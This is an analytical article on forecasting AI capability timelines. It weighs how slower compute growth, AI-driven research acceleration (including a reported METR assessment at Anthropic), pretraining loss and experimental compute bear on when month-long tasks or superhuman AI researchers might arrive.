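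The example assumes a severe slowdown, in which algorithmic progress halves along with physical compute growth. If physical compute supplies 0.7 of the original 1 OOM a year and only that part halves, reaching a working month takes 21 months instead of 27. How much a compute slowdown matters therefore depends on whether better algorithms need more compute.

### Estimating the effect of a slowdown

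Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, assume that they do. In their model, the time horizon depends on effective training compute, and algorithms improve because researchers use compute to run experiments. New ideas may get harder to find, so algorithmic efficiency settles into growing at a fixed multiple of the rate at which experimental compute grows. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of research compute, the result is simple:

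growth rate of time horizons = constant × growth rate of research compute

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of time horizons, as in the harsh version of the example.

Historical data is a poor test of this, because compute, algorithms and horizons all improved together. The researchers instead compared models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which differ in size but were trained in nearly the same way. They measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen models' horizons from other benchmarks.

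On logarithmic scales, the relationship was close to a straight line over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had divided compute between model size and data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times longer if the algorithms stay the same. The line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers didn't consider two families decisive.

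If compute growth slows from about 2028, as in OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time is projected to arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years, because more of the progress has to happen after the slowdown. Delays are also longer if returns to compute diminish, as the curve fitted to the data implies. AI that completes week-long tasks half the time would then arrive seven years late, compared with two years if the trend line stays straight.

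These dates are already too late for the nearer milestones, because they start from a trend in which the length of tasks AI can complete doubles only every seven months. If it doubles every four months, AI would complete tasks that take a person a working month, with 50% reliability, before 2028, and OpenAI's projected slowdown would hardly delay this. The calculation is still relevant to more distant milestones.

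Growth in compute could slow because larger projects take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long developers must wait for compute after they decide to pay for it. Buying up to $1 billion of chips takes about half a year, a data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years, and a new cutting-edge chip factory costing around $300 billion takes four to five. If investors wait to see what one project delivers before funding another ten times larger, a lead time of four to five years would limit investment growth to between 1.6x and 1.8x a year.

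Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used a compute projection as well as a capability trend in their forecast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, they compared measured progress with AI 2027, an earlier scenario in which AI automates all coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside AI's own contribution to research, they expected progress to be slower than this, because training compute and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly.

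### When progress speeds up without faster compute growth

The assumption that research depends only on compute leaves out labour. Whitfill and his co-authors tested it by adding human researchers to their model, using OpenAI's research workforce, which had been growing by a factor of 1.6 a year. Halving compute growth then slowed the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But AI labour could grow much faster than a human workforce, and the model explicitly excludes a feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute.

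Evidence that AI labour matters came in November 2026, after METR's staff spent 11 weeks investigating research at Anthropic. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports their main figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, so a forecaster who tracked only training compute would have missed the change.

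Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of what Anthropic removed also had several plausible interpretations. The finding still counts against any forecast in which capability growth can speed up only if compute growth does.

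METR's report also shifted a forecast considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. Kokotajlo's median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, had been about the end of 2028. In the update, every author expected one during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and METR's report was the largest single reason.

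Two of their simple methods ignore compute. Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report from using AI gives mid-2028, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. The claim that compute data are redundant is strongest for dates this close, when ignoring compute is reasonable because companies are already building most of the large data centres they could use by then.

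Capability trends can mislead too. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts built on benchmark tasks greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, the length of real OpenAI tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. His evidence doesn't cover Anthropic, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's assessment. If he is right, extending a benchmark trend gives dates that are too early even when compute keeps growing.

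Compute data can also help explain why a trend has changed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's base models, which have been through pretraining (the initial training on text and code) but no further training, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

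The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and compute and only partly to automation. To separate those causes, an outsider would need to know how much compute each model took. If larger training runs caused most of the change, the faster decline should end when OpenAI can no longer expand them so quickly, but if better algorithms did, it could continue through a slowdown in chips. The same curve supports both forecasts, and compute data would help a forecaster choose between them.

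### Which compute should a forecaster count?

Training compute has become a weaker guide to capability. GPT-5, for example, outperformed GPT-4.5 even though Epoch AI estimates that it took less training compute. According to a 2025 Redwood Research post, GPT-5 probably didn't start from a much better pretrained model, and this is some evidence that OpenAI expected better returns from reinforcement learning than from more pretraining.

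OpenAI's total research compute, however, kept growing. Final training runs are a small part of that total. Whitfill and colleagues assume a tenth, citing an Epoch AI analysis which found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Because this share is so small, the final run can shrink while research compute grows rapidly. If a company doubles its total research compute and cuts the share for final training from 10% to 4%, its final training compute falls by a fifth while its compute for everything else more than doubles.

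The results also suggest how much a forecaster misses by counting only training compute. At OpenAI, research compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, so a tenfold increase in research compute accompanied a roughly tenfold increase in time horizons. The slope from the Llama and Qwen models implies that a tenfold increase in training compute alone would lengthen time horizons by a factor of 2.8. Better algorithms would have to supply the remaining factor of about 3.5. Both figures are rough, but they support counting the compute that researchers use for experiments.

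Pretraining hasn't permanently lost its importance either. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing that it still brings gains. In August, the AI Futures Project had mentioned a rumoured "pretraining overhang" that might produce faster progress than its model predicted, and admitted that its compute data didn't account for this precisely. The phrase suggests that developers had room to expand pretraining quickly after concentrating on other methods. If so, total compute would have been a better warning of the acceleration in 2026 than the size of the runs before it.

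Pachocki proposes tracking loss because it can keep falling after benchmarks become too easy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who considers loss much better than compute alone for setting limits on AI development, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. Unlike a count of chips, loss reflects better algorithms as well as larger runs. But base-model loss leaves out reinforcement learning, and OpenAI measured it on its own code, so outsiders can't score other companies' models on the same test.

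Inference, the computation a model does while answering, further complicates the count because a model from a single training run can have several levels of capability, depending on how much inference it uses. The AI Futures Project now calls the idea that training compute is a single number that determines capability "increasingly fraught", although its forecasting model still relies on effective compute.

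Compute is still worth tracking, since reinforcement learning, experiments and inference all run on the same chips. Chip sales and data-centre capacity are more useful to track than estimates for individual models, because those totals don't change when a developer moves chips from one use to another. To make forecasts from the totals, we also need to know how developers split compute between research and serving customers, which they seldom publish.
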